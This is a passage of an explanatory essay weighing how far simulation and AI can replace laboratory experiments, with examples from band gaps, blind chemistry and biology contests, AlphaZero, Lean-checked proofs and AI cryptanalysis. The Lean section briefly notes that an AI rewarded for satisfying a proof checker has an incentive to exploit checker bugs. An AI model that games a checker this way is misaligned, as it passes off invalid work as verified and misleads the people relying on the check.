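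But the physicist's target for error is smaller than the typical disagreement between measurements. Carvalho and colleagues found 249 materials with more than one published band gap measurement, and the median difference between the highest and lowest values was 0.20 eV. The best calculations can also expose experimental mistakes. Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 3.98 eV for beryllium selenide, far below a published value of 5.5 eV. They concluded that the experiment behind the higher value had measured a different property, and another experiment had found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV.

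Some of the agreement between calculation and measurement is luck. For diamond, the best method gives a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation leaves out the vibration of the atoms, which would lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, and a second error happens to cancel most of that omission. Nobody could have known this from the calculation alone, and errors may not cancel in a material that nobody has measured.

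Other disagreements arise because the real material differs from the simulated one. The calculated band gap of copper sulphide, Cu₂S, is zero for the ideal crystal structure, while experiments give 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real samples are disordered and don't contain copper and sulphur in exactly the ideal proportions. No improvement in the method would fix this disagreement without information about the sample. Großmann and colleagues also took their crystal structures from experiments, so even their successful predictions relied on measured atomic positions.

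Corrections learned from measured band gaps can also make fast calculations much more accurate. Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network on 752 materials to predict the difference between the calculated and measured gap, then added the predicted difference to new calculations. On a benchmark of 132 materials, this reduced the average error of a semi-local functional from 1.13 to 0.41 eV, or to 0.48 eV for materials outside the training data. GW had an error of 0.28 eV but required at least 1,000 times as much computation.

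An error of this size still matters when choosing materials. Carvalho and colleagues looked at 73 materials with measured band gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, which would suit a solar cell. The corrected calculations put only 31 of them in that range. Someone who tested only those 31 would miss more than half of the suitable materials. Because of the optimizer's curse, the candidates that looked best would also, on average, turn out worse than calculated.

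Networks trained on calculated gaps alone do worse. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these networks made large errors on measured gaps. Training on calculated gaps first and then adding measured ones helped most when measurements were few. This approach did the most harm for silicides and antimonides, the two groups whose DFT gaps were furthest off. The networks may have learned DFT's errors, although both groups were also small.

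### Skala, a learned functional

Greater accuracy now takes less extra computation than when the physicist wrote. The physicist expected machine learning mainly to speed up DFT, but acknowledged that someone might find a better functional. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, have since trained one, called Skala.

Skala starts from the same easily computed information as a semi-local functional. A neural network then combines information from many points around each atom, which lets it learn the longer-range effects that hybrid functionals capture through exact exchange. Removing the part of the network that combines information across points roughly doubled the error.

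The 2026 version of Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which the researchers calculated with methods of about CCSD(T) quality. The rest came from public collections of similar or better accuracy. The researchers tested Skala on GMTKN55, which contains 55 sets of chemical energies, after removing from the training data any molecules with more than two atoms that matched those in the test. Skala's overall error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid tested, 5.6 for the best semi-local functional and 6.4 for the popular hybrid B3LYP. In the part of the calculation that depends on the functional, hybrids took 3 to 6 times as long as Skala.

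The overall score is a weighted average, so it isn't the error to expect for any particular reaction. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error was 0.92 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy, on the 183 of 200 molecules that suit CCSD(T). For a varied set of reaction barriers, its average error was 1.75 kcal/mol, enough to change a rate about 19-fold, and two of the hybrids did clearly better. Benchmarks with published answers can also make a method look more accurate than it is, which is why chemists hold blind contests in predicting crystal structures and drug binding.

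Skala's performance depends heavily on what its training data cover. An earlier version, trained only on molecules in their most stable shapes and along reaction paths, was mediocre at predicting shapes. After the researchers added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, Skala predicted shapes as well as the best hybrid functionals.

Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, tested Skala on crystals, although its training data covered only molecules and atoms. For 13 forms of ice, the average error in the energy holding the crystal together was only 0.28 kcal/mol per molecule, relative to a very accurate type of calculation. For 15 materials, the average error in the band gap was 0.43 eV, about the same as for a widely used hybrid functional and far lower than the 1.41 eV for LDA.

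But Skala underestimated the distances between atoms in all ten solids on which Pototschnig and colleagues tested it, by about 1.6 per cent on average. This did not affect the band-gap results, because those calculations used measured atomic positions, which someone designing a new solid would not have. Overall, Skala transferred to crystals better than one might have expected, but users could not have known in advance which properties it would get right.

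### The FeMo-cofactor and quantum computers

Some molecules are hard to model accurately with either DFT or CCSD(T). The best-known example is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom. It sits inside nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The cluster is hard to model because many of its electrons are unpaired and can be arranged in different ways with almost the same energy.

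Researchers often use a simplified model of the cofactor, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, to estimate what quantum computers could do for chemistry. The electrons can fill those orbitals in more than 10³⁵ ways, all of which a quantum computer could represent with 152 qubits. Many people thought the calculation would never be possible on ordinary computers. One earlier attempt had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

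Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy on ordinary computers (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They found that the lowest-energy state is fairly simple, rather than a complicated blend of a huge number of arrangements of electrons. Many other fairly simple states compete with it, so the problem is mostly to find out which one has the lowest energy.

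The unpaired electrons on each iron atom act together like a small magnet that points up or down, and there are 35 patterns to consider. For each pattern, there are 18 ways to choose which three iron atoms hold an extra electron, and each extra electron can go into one of five orbitals. That makes 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 starting points. Zhai and colleagues ran a quick calculation on all of them, kept 840, and then applied slower, more accurate methods to fewer and fewer states until three remained.

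They also let electrons of opposite spin occupy different orbitals, which makes each state much simpler to describe. This breaks a symmetry of the true solution, but they expected the resulting error to be less than 1 kcal/mol.

Zhai and colleagues calculated the final energy with two very different methods: coupled cluster, which works best when the starting point is close to the answer, and the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which works best when the electrons' states are not too strongly entangled. The two results agreed closely. The team put the uncertainty of the average at 0.31 kcal/mol, or 1.25 kcal/mol on a more cautious reading. Both figures rely on extrapolation, for which they have no formal theory. Before extrapolation, the DMRG energy was 8.76 kcal/mol above their estimate.

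The calculation took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the main part would take 46 seconds on the supercomputer Frontier running at full theoretical speed, and that the second method could reach an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol without extrapolation in about 23 hours. A recent estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours, but it assumes that the computer is given a starting state that resembles the answer, so it would benefit from the same insight. These three times are hypothetical, but they make this problem a weaker argument for quantum computers than it seemed. Quantum computers could still help check the extrapolation and study molecules whose states are less simple.

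This result is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the argument. People solved a particular hard problem despite an exponential worst case once they understood it better, and a more capable reasoner might find many more such shortcuts. But the insight removed the need for a more powerful computer, not the need for an experiment.

The model also simplifies the real enzyme by leaving out many orbitals, replacing most of the surrounding protein with a uniform medium, and keeping the atoms still. No experiment could measure its total energy. Zhai and colleagues then studied more realistic versions, with up to 404 orbitals or with the average effect of a moving protein. The same three families of states had the lowest energies, but the uncertainty rose to about 5 kcal/mol, too large to rank them. An experiment that labelled particular iron atoms had already ruled out one of the three as the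 lowest state. The calculations took the positions of the atoms from X-ray measurements and covered only the enzyme at rest, not the reaction that makes ammonia.

### Machine-learned potentials

Even DFT is too slow to follow thousands of atoms through millions of small time steps, so chemists increasingly use machine-learned interatomic potentials. These models, usually neural networks, are trained on DFT calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. *Universal Machine Learning Potential for Systems with Reduced Dimensionality* (2025) puts the computation they need close to that of a force field. Early versions covered one material each, but according to *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025), researchers now aim for single models that cover much of chemistry.

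Developers usually train these models on some DFT results and test them on others. A good score shows that a model imitates DFT well, but not that DFT is right. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead compared six models with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two of the models failed on more than 85 per cent of the minerals, either because the simulation broke down or the results had very large errors. Two others completed every simulation. A model's errors early in a simulation were a poor predictor of later failure.

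Even the best models typically had density errors above the 2 to 3 per cent that Mannan and colleagues take as the limit for practical use. They also tested a newer model, UMA, whose training data included about 500 million structures. It completed every simulation, but its average error was 5.3 per cent for density and 77 per cent for the shear modulus, a measure of stiffness. More calculated data had made the model more stable, but not accurate enough for practical use. The errors were larger for kinds of material that were rare in the training data, so DFT was not the only cause of error.

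Dral and colleagues show that a model trained on quantum-chemical calculations can be more accurate than the methods that produced its training data, which most researchers believe is impossible. They trained a single model on results from several quantum methods of increasing accuracy, then used a standard formula to extrapolate from its predictions towards the result of a still better method. For ammonia, the model's average error was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in its training data.

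The target in that test was itself a calculation, but they also compared the model with an experiment. Ammonia can turn inside out like an umbrella, and quantum tunnelling through the barrier splits one of its energy levels by a tiny amount. The measured splitting is 0.793 cm⁻¹. The model gave 0.754 with the extrapolation and 0.669 when it only reproduced the best method in its training data. The extrapolation moved the prediction closer to the measured value without using that value as an input. However, ammonia has only four atoms, and the approach works because chemists already know how the errors of these methods shrink from one level to the next.

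Measurements can also correct a potential directly. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained a group of potentials on several quantum methods and calibrated them with measured properties of simple molecules and solids. The potentials then predicted the density and structure of liquids as accurately as the best quantum method, although the calibration included no liquids. The spread among their predictions also indicated how far to trust them. A designer screening many candidates needs such an error estimate, and here it came from experiments on much simpler substances.

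### The measurements behind the calculated data

Skala learned from calculations, and its predictions can in turn train faster models. Luise and colleagues hope to extend accuracy from small molecules to large ones this way. Each step replaces many experiments or lengthy calculations. But people trust the 400,000 energies Skala learned from only because chemists had compared the methods behind them with experiments and found them accurate to within 1 kcal/mol. If those methods were wrong for some kind of molecule, Skala would reproduce the error, and so would any model trained on its output.

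For molecules made of main-group elements, such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, calculations have been checked extensively and can currently often replace measurements of reaction energies. For transition metals, Skala is only about as good as older functionals. Luise and colleagues say that it will need much more reference data, and that nobody yet knows how to calculate such data accurately in large amounts for molecules with strongly interacting electrons.

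The work on the FeMo-cofactor suggests that one way to check a calculation is to compare the results of two unrelated methods. If they agree, both have probably solved the model correctly, but the model may still omit something that matters in the real molecule. Checking for that requires a measurement, such as the one that ruled out a family of states in nitrogenase.

Once somebody has made the measurements, however, many others can benefit from them. Anyone can download Skala, whereas a state's records of weapons tests are useful only to those who can see them. A newcomer with a modest computer thus gains much of the value of decades of laboratory work on small molecules without repeating any of it. For an unfamiliar kind of solid or molecular machine, the newcomer would have far less to rely on and would have to make and test some samples to learn how large the errors were.

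## Blind tests in chemistry and biology

Benchmark scores can overstate a method's accuracy even when nobody cheats. Developers usually try several versions of a method and publish the one that agrees best with the known answers, so the optimizer's curse applies to methods as well as designs. A machine-learning model's training data may also have included the answers, or something very similar.

In a blind test, people submit their predictions before they know the answer, so they can't adjust their methods to fit it. The organisers then report all the entries, including failures that might otherwise go unpublished. Some organisers already have the answer and keep it secret. Others send the predictions to a laboratory for testing, so nobody knows the answer in advance.

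### Crystal structures

The molecules of one substance can often pack into several different crystals, called polymorphs. The packing affects how well a medicine dissolves and how much of it the body absorbs. Manufacturers usually want the most stable form, because a less stable one may turn into it later. Researchers use crystal structure prediction to try to find that form from a drawing of the molecule.

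The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction since 1999. The seventh ran from October 2020 to 2022, and its seven targets included a drug candidate, agrochemicals, a food flavouring and a material for electronics. According to CCDC's *Conclusions of the 7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test*, for each target at least one group predicted the observed structure. This is impressive, but 28 groups took part, and someone relying on the predictions would have needed to know which group to believe.

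The organisers therefore tested the generation of candidate structures separately from their ranking. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024) reports the ranking stage, in which 22 groups ranked lists of 100 or 500 candidates for five of the targets. This was easier than a real search, because the organisers had put known structures on the lists. The test of the copper compound wasn't truly blind, because other researchers published its structure while the test was under way. For another target, a software limitation led the organisers to leave the exact structure off the list, so they judged the entries only on the core of the molecule.

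Ranking is difficult because rival crystal forms usually differ in energy by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and almost always by less than 8. Good DFT calculations have errors of about 3 kJ/mol in these comparisons. Even "chemical accuracy", 4.2 kJ/mol, isn't enough. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 kJ/mol, calculations will rank two forms that differ by 1.5 kJ/mol correctly only 69 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for two forms that differ by 8.

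One agrochemical target had two known forms that most calculations put within 3 kJ/mol of each other. Only five of 20 groups ranked them in the right order. Four others lost one of the forms because their methods turned it into a different structure during refinement. Results were much better for a salt, where every group that applied DFT to the whole crystal ranked the more stable known form first out of 500 candidates.

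Three groups used DFT, allowed for the effects of temperature, and agreed with experiment within the expected error on every target but one. They reported using about 10 million, 6.2 million and 1.7 million processor-core hours, which would take about 14 months, eight and a half months and ten weeks on a computer with 1,000 cores. A group using a machine-learned potential did well on many targets but still used 1.4 million core hours in all. The quickest method, a geometric rule that ignored energy, took only 10 core hours but performed poorly. Hunnisett and colleagues conclude that the best calculations need so much computing that researchers will have to weigh them against laboratory work.

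The exception was target XXXII, the drug candidate. Experimenters had determined two of its crystal structures and seen signs of several other forms in poor-quality X-ray patterns. No group's calculations put either known form within 3 kJ/mol of the most stable candidate, and the DFT groups consistently found a gap of more than 4 kJ/mol. Hunnisett and colleagues suggest that there is a more stable form nobody has observed yet. This is plausible, because an earlier study estimated that the most stable form is still undiscovered for 15 to 45 per cent of drug compounds in late development.

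But the methods may share an error. Only four groups agreed with experiments on which of the two known forms is more stable at room temperature, and none of the four used DFT on the whole crystal. Experimenters also tried and failed to reproduce the unresolved forms, though that doesn't rule out a more stable form, since crystals can be very slow to appear. Growing the missing crystal would settle the question, which repeating the calculation with similar methods can't do.

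Calculations can also correct experiments. One group proposed a better room-temperature structure for one of the known forms of XXXII, and later nuclear magnetic resonance measurements supported it. For another target, the calculations depended on experimental data. It had an unusually complicated repeating unit that a standard search would have missed, and groups found it because the organisers had supplied an X-ray pattern from a powder of the real substance.

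### Finding molecules that bind to a protein

Most medicines work by attaching to a particular protein. Drug developers begin by looking for a "hit", a molecule that attaches to the protein at all, and then try to improve it. The CACHE challenges (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) test how well computational methods find hits. Each team chooses up to 100 molecules from a supplier's catalogue, and the organisers buy and test them. Teams with promising molecules can then choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round, which helps to identify false positives.

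The target in the first challenge was part of LRRK2, the protein most often mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. Researchers had measured the structure of this part but knew of no molecule that bound to it. Li, Ackloo and colleagues report in *CACHE Challenge #1* that 73 of the 1,955 molecules chosen by 23 teams bound with a dissociation constant below 150 micromolar (μM). The dissociation constant is the concentration at which half of the protein has a molecule attached, so a lower constant means stronger binding. A finished medicine often binds at least a thousand times more strongly than this threshold requires.

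Liessmann, Eisenhuth and colleagues (2025) report in *Cache* that the median team found two binders, the best found 11, and some found none. After the second round, two kinds of test had confirmed seven families of molecules. Li and colleagues concluded that recent advances were not enough for difficult targets.

The table gives the results of the first four challenges. The criteria differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

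| Challenge | Molecules tested in the first round | Binders | Rate | What counted as a binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 | 3.7% | Dissociation constant below 150 μM in one kind of test |
| 2, coronavirus | 1,957 | about 14 | 0.7% | Binding in the same kind of test |
| 3, coronavirus | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% | Binding confirmed at a series of concentrations |
| 4, cancer | 1,688 | 2 | 0.1% | Clear confirmation after both rounds |

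The figures for the second challenge come from Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025). Wang, Mettu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV-2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot*, give the average hit rate as 2 per cent, presumably because they counted differently. Their team found four binders among 79 molecules, and 13 of the 23 teams found none.

In the third challenge, the organisers asked for molecules unlike those already published. Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CACHE Challenge #3*, report that more than 85 per cent of the molecules chosen were new. But 27 of the 28 that bound contained a familiar group of atoms that mimics part of the protein's natural partner. The teams could find new molecules containing this group, several of which bound fairly strongly, but they had much less success finding molecules that bound without it.

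There may be few or no other solutions, since the site evolved to recognise that natural partner. X-ray measurements showed a few molecules of other kinds attached to the protein, but most bound too weakly for other tests to measure. Some teams used no machine learning, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. Herasymenko and colleagues conclude that machine learning helps but doesn't consistently beat physics-based methods. Volunteers playing an online design game produced one of the better molecules, with software ranking their designs.

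The fourth challenge went worse. Chemists already knew of more than 800 related molecules that bound to the target protein, and the teams again had to find something new. CACHE clearly confirmed two binders, one of them chemically new, and gave 13 of the 23 teams a score of zero. The protein changes shape a great deal, which makes binding hard to predict.

Conscience (2025), an organisation that supports the challenges, announced these results in June 2025. Applications for CACHE's *Challenge #8* were open from February to April 2026. Results appear long after the predictions. For example, Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, but they had searched a catalogue downloaded in November 2022 for their first round. The published results are therefore a poor guide to what the newest AI systems could do.

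Computation has done much better on some well-studied proteins. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a review, describes a project in which an AI program designed molecules for one of them, the adenosine A2A receptor. Chemists made nine of the molecules, and eight bound to the receptor, three of them very strongly. But this was a single published success rather than a contest that also counted the failures. According to the review, researchers have tested most such programs only by computation.

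### How many laboratory tests a screen can save

Liessmann and colleagues' entry in the first CACHE challenge shows how much laboratory work computational screening can save. Their catalogue contained about 19.5 billion molecules, far too many to simulate one by one, so their program examined about 434,000. It started with random molecules, estimated how well each fit the target protein, and recombined the best ones over 30 generations. After further calculations and a review by chemists, the team had 101 of these molecules tested, and one bound. They used that result to choose 37 more for the second round, and two met the threshold.

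That makes three hits from 138 tests, or 2.17 per cent. Liessmann and colleagues put the usual rate for laboratory screening without such guidance at 0.01 to 0.14 per cent. The average number of tests per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate:

- computer-guided: 1/0.0217 ≈ 46 tests
- unguided, at the higher rate: 1/0.0014 ≈ 700 tests
- unguided, at the lower rate: 1/0.0001 = 10,000 tests

On these figures, computation cuts the number of tests by a factor of 15 to 220. Someone who wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit needs about three times as many tests in each case, or roughly 140 with guidance and 2,100 to 30,000 without.

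The comparison probably makes the computer look better than it is, because CACHE accepted very weak binders, whereas laboratory screens often look for stronger ones. The 2.17 per cent also includes the second round, which benefited from a measured hit. In the first round alone, the team found one hit in 101 tests. With only three hits in total, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 per cent. No second kind of test firmly confirmed any of the three. The hit rate also depends on the target. The 0.1 per cent rate in the fourth challenge is no better than some unguided screens achieve, although an unguided screen of that protein might have done even worse.

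The search also ran into the optimizer's curse. The scoring formula overrated molecules containing a tetrazole, a ring of one carbon and four nitrogen atoms. Of the 10,000 best-scoring molecules, 6,117 contained one. Of the 94 such molecules submitted by all teams in the first round, 73 came from this team. Liessmann and colleagues suspect that their program favoured molecules that the scoring formula overrated because they had so many possible attachment points that the simulation could easily find an apparent fit.

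Measured hits make the next round of computation more productive. In *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain*, Gusev, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) started from two of their own first-round hits and searched 5.5 billion molecules for similar ones. They calculated binding energies for 672 of them, using a machine-learning model to choose which to simulate next. Eight of the 35 molecules tested (23 per cent) were binders at a threshold of 250 μM. At the stricter threshold of 150 μM, Liessmann and colleagues report that no team's second-round rate exceeded 12.5 per cent.

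The calculated binding energies were wrong by 2.69 kcal/mol on average, equivalent to a nearly hundredfold error in the dissociation constant. The simulations were still useful for choosing what to test, but they couldn't replace laboratory testing.

### Protein structures

CACHE's organisers were inspired by CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which has run blind contests every two years since 1994. CASP teams receive the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predict how the chain folds, while the structure that experimenters have measured is still unpublished.

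For single proteins, computation can now often replace the experiment. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found that for each part of each target, at least one team had predicted the overall fold correctly. But this ability came from data rather than the laws of physics. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that made the breakthrough in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some five decades, and from the sequences of related proteins.

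Predictions are less reliable where data are scarcer. Laboratories have measured far fewer structures of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, than of proteins. Kretsch and colleagues found in *Assessment of Nucleic Acid Structure Prediction in CASP16* (2025) that the accuracy of predictions still depended heavily on whether a similar structure was already available.

Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell a chemist how strongly a given molecule will bind to it. In CASP16, teams had to rank drug-like molecules by the strength of their binding. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues scored them with Kendall's τ in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (2025):

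τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The best score was 0.42, so about 71 per cent of pairs were in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. Because the measurements contain errors, even a perfect method would be expected to score only about 0.73, or 86 per cent of pairs. Giving the teams the measured structures of the molecules attached to their proteins did not improve the rankings, so the main weakness was in estimating how strongly the molecules bind.

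### Responses of cells

A cell contains thousands of kinds of interacting molecules, and nobody can write down equations for all of them. Researchers instead train neural networks on gene activity measured in large numbers of cells, hoping to predict the effects of altering a gene.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven of these models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). They used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

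change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

where each change is in the logarithm of a gene's activity. All seven models had larger errors than this sum. When the task was to predict the effect of altering a gene that the models had never seen altered, none of them consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of the responses in the training data.

This was an out-of-sample test rather than a blind one, because the answers were already public. That would tend to help the models, which makes their failure more striking. But *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common measures of error are misleading. Most genes barely respond to any one alteration, so predicting the average response scores well even though it misses what is distinctive about each case. Some deep-learning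 models do beat the average on measures that better reward predicting those distinctive effects. The argument is persuasive for the comparison with the average, but less so for the comparison with the additive rule, which uses real information about both genes.

The additive rule saves many experiments, because measuring 100 single genes gives predictions for all 4,950 possible pairs. But it fails when two genes interact, and those are often the pairs biologists most want to find.

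### Getting it right the first time

In these tests, computation mostly reduces the number of experiments needed. It comes closest to replacing them in predicting the folds of single proteins, a problem on which laboratories had already collected an enormous amount of data. Finding a first hit for an unfamiliar protein still takes dozens or hundreds of laboratory tests.

The difference matters even more for a design with many new parts. Suppose that a device needs ten new molecules, each binding to its own target, and that their chances of success are independent. At the adenosine receptor project's success rate of eight in nine, the chance that all ten work at the first attempt is 31 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a clever designer could build in several guesses at once. With three candidates for each part, the chance of having at least one working candidate for every part rises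 to almost 99 per cent. At Liessmann and colleagues' rate of 2.17 per cent, the designer would need about 300 candidates for each part to do as well. A device could hardly include them all, so someone would have to test them first.

A far better reasoner might raise the hit rate for unfamiliar proteins to the level that people have reached with familiar ones. The contests can't rule that out, but they offer a way to test it. If an AI could design such a device without experiments, nearly all of the molecules it entered in a CACHE challenge should bind.

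## Experiments with AI trained in simulation

Chemists usually use a simulator to calculate one number at a time. An AI can also train inside a simulator, practising a task millions of times and keeping whatever works. How much real-world data this training can replace depends mainly on whether the simulator is exact. A computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, so a player who learned there can move to a physical board without relearning anything. A pilot trained on a simulated drone may crash a real one, because the simulation only approximates how the real drone flies.

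### Games and self-play

In self-play, an AI learns a game by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known example, started with the rules of chess but no human games to study, so at first it moved at random (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, the result it expects, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network to explore 800 continuations. The share of this exploration that goes to each move, π, is usually a better guide than p because it reflects what might happen later in the game. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

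l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gives a player's position a value of 0.6 and that player goes on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. The term with π and p pulls the network's first guesses towards the moves that the search rated highly, and the last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then plays the next games.

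The rules always give the correct value of z, so AlphaZero could generate as much correct data as its computers allowed. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would take about 5,000 years of continuous play at an hour a game. After four hours, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program built on decades of human expertise. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may have weakened it, but AlphaZero also beat a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess) by 90 games to 8.

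AlphaZero discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often. It could not have reached this standard by memorising positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, and AlphaZero trained on at most 2.9 billion.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero's search worked so well because it averages over many lines of play, so errors in its scores tend to cancel. A conventional chess program picks the line with the best score, so the largest errors determine the move, much like the optimizer's curse.

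Self-play works so well in chess because the rules are exact and quick to compute. Physicists also know the rules for electrons, but simulating electrons exactly takes far too much computation to repeat for 44 million practice runs.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Computer programs can also check mathematical proofs exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An AI can propose a step, find out at once whether it is valid, and try again. It doesn't need any observations of the world, because the axioms already determine whether a step is valid.

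Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, though people had expected it to take years. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, and succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to be proved.

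If each of those 29,500 theorems had a 99.99 per cent chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that they were all right would be only about 5 per cent. The computational physicist similarly objected that errors in Yudkowsky's scenario would accumulate from one stage of the plan to the next. Lean prevents this by rejecting a faulty step immediately, but a designer of molecular machinery can check each step reliably only in the laboratory.

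The mathematics behind the Fermat proof was three decades old, but AI has also proved new theorems. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The experts checked the proof before making it public. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. It was harder to determine whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

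At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. An earlier update from Douglas and colleagues describes the experts comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lean could not do this work, which resembles validation.

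The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example of the same difficulty in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Suppose someone states Fermat's theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as grammatical, and a careless reader will misunderstand what a proof of it would mean.

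Such mistakes are harder to spot in advanced mathematics. The company Axiom Math has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of unusual groups called sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

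The checker can also contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. An AI rewarded for satisfying a checker has an incentive to find such bugs, just as a robot can learn to exploit errors in a simulator. But a bug in Lean is much easier to deal with than an unknown force in the world, because programmers can inspect the code and correct it for everyone.

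Proving a theorem about a model doesn't show how well the model fits the world. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* describes another of OpenAI's results, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to calculate the flow of air and water. Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a case in which a fluid starts out moving smoothly, under a smooth outside force, but the equations eventually stop having a smooth solution.

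The proof OpenAI says it found means that the Navier-Stokes equations break down under certain conditions. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* comments that the laws of physics do, at least in theory, which is less accurate. The equations treat water as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so they would stop describing it before the breakdown. Nobody could learn from the proof alone what real water does in such conditions.

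### Software and cryptography

Software is unusual among strategic targets because an attacker can often obtain an exact copy and run it on their own computer with the same results. An AI can therefore look for flaws in the copy, try to exploit them, and discard the attempts that fail. The owner of the original doesn't see those failures, so Yudkowsky's worry that people would notice a thousand failed tries doesn't apply.

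A published cipher is even easier to study, because it is just mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two schemes. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours. Neither result affected any system then in use.

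Other people could check the HAWK result without a laboratory. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack finishes in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can test it. The AES result was a subtler speedup. A formal proof can help confirm a claim like that, but experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, as they did with Yang–Mills.

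In a joint statement at the start of December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then announced more serious findings. Researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic schemes that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics of these schemes, they are as old as the schemes themselves. The companies told the US government, which has called for a faster move to "post-quantum" standards that don't share these weaknesses.

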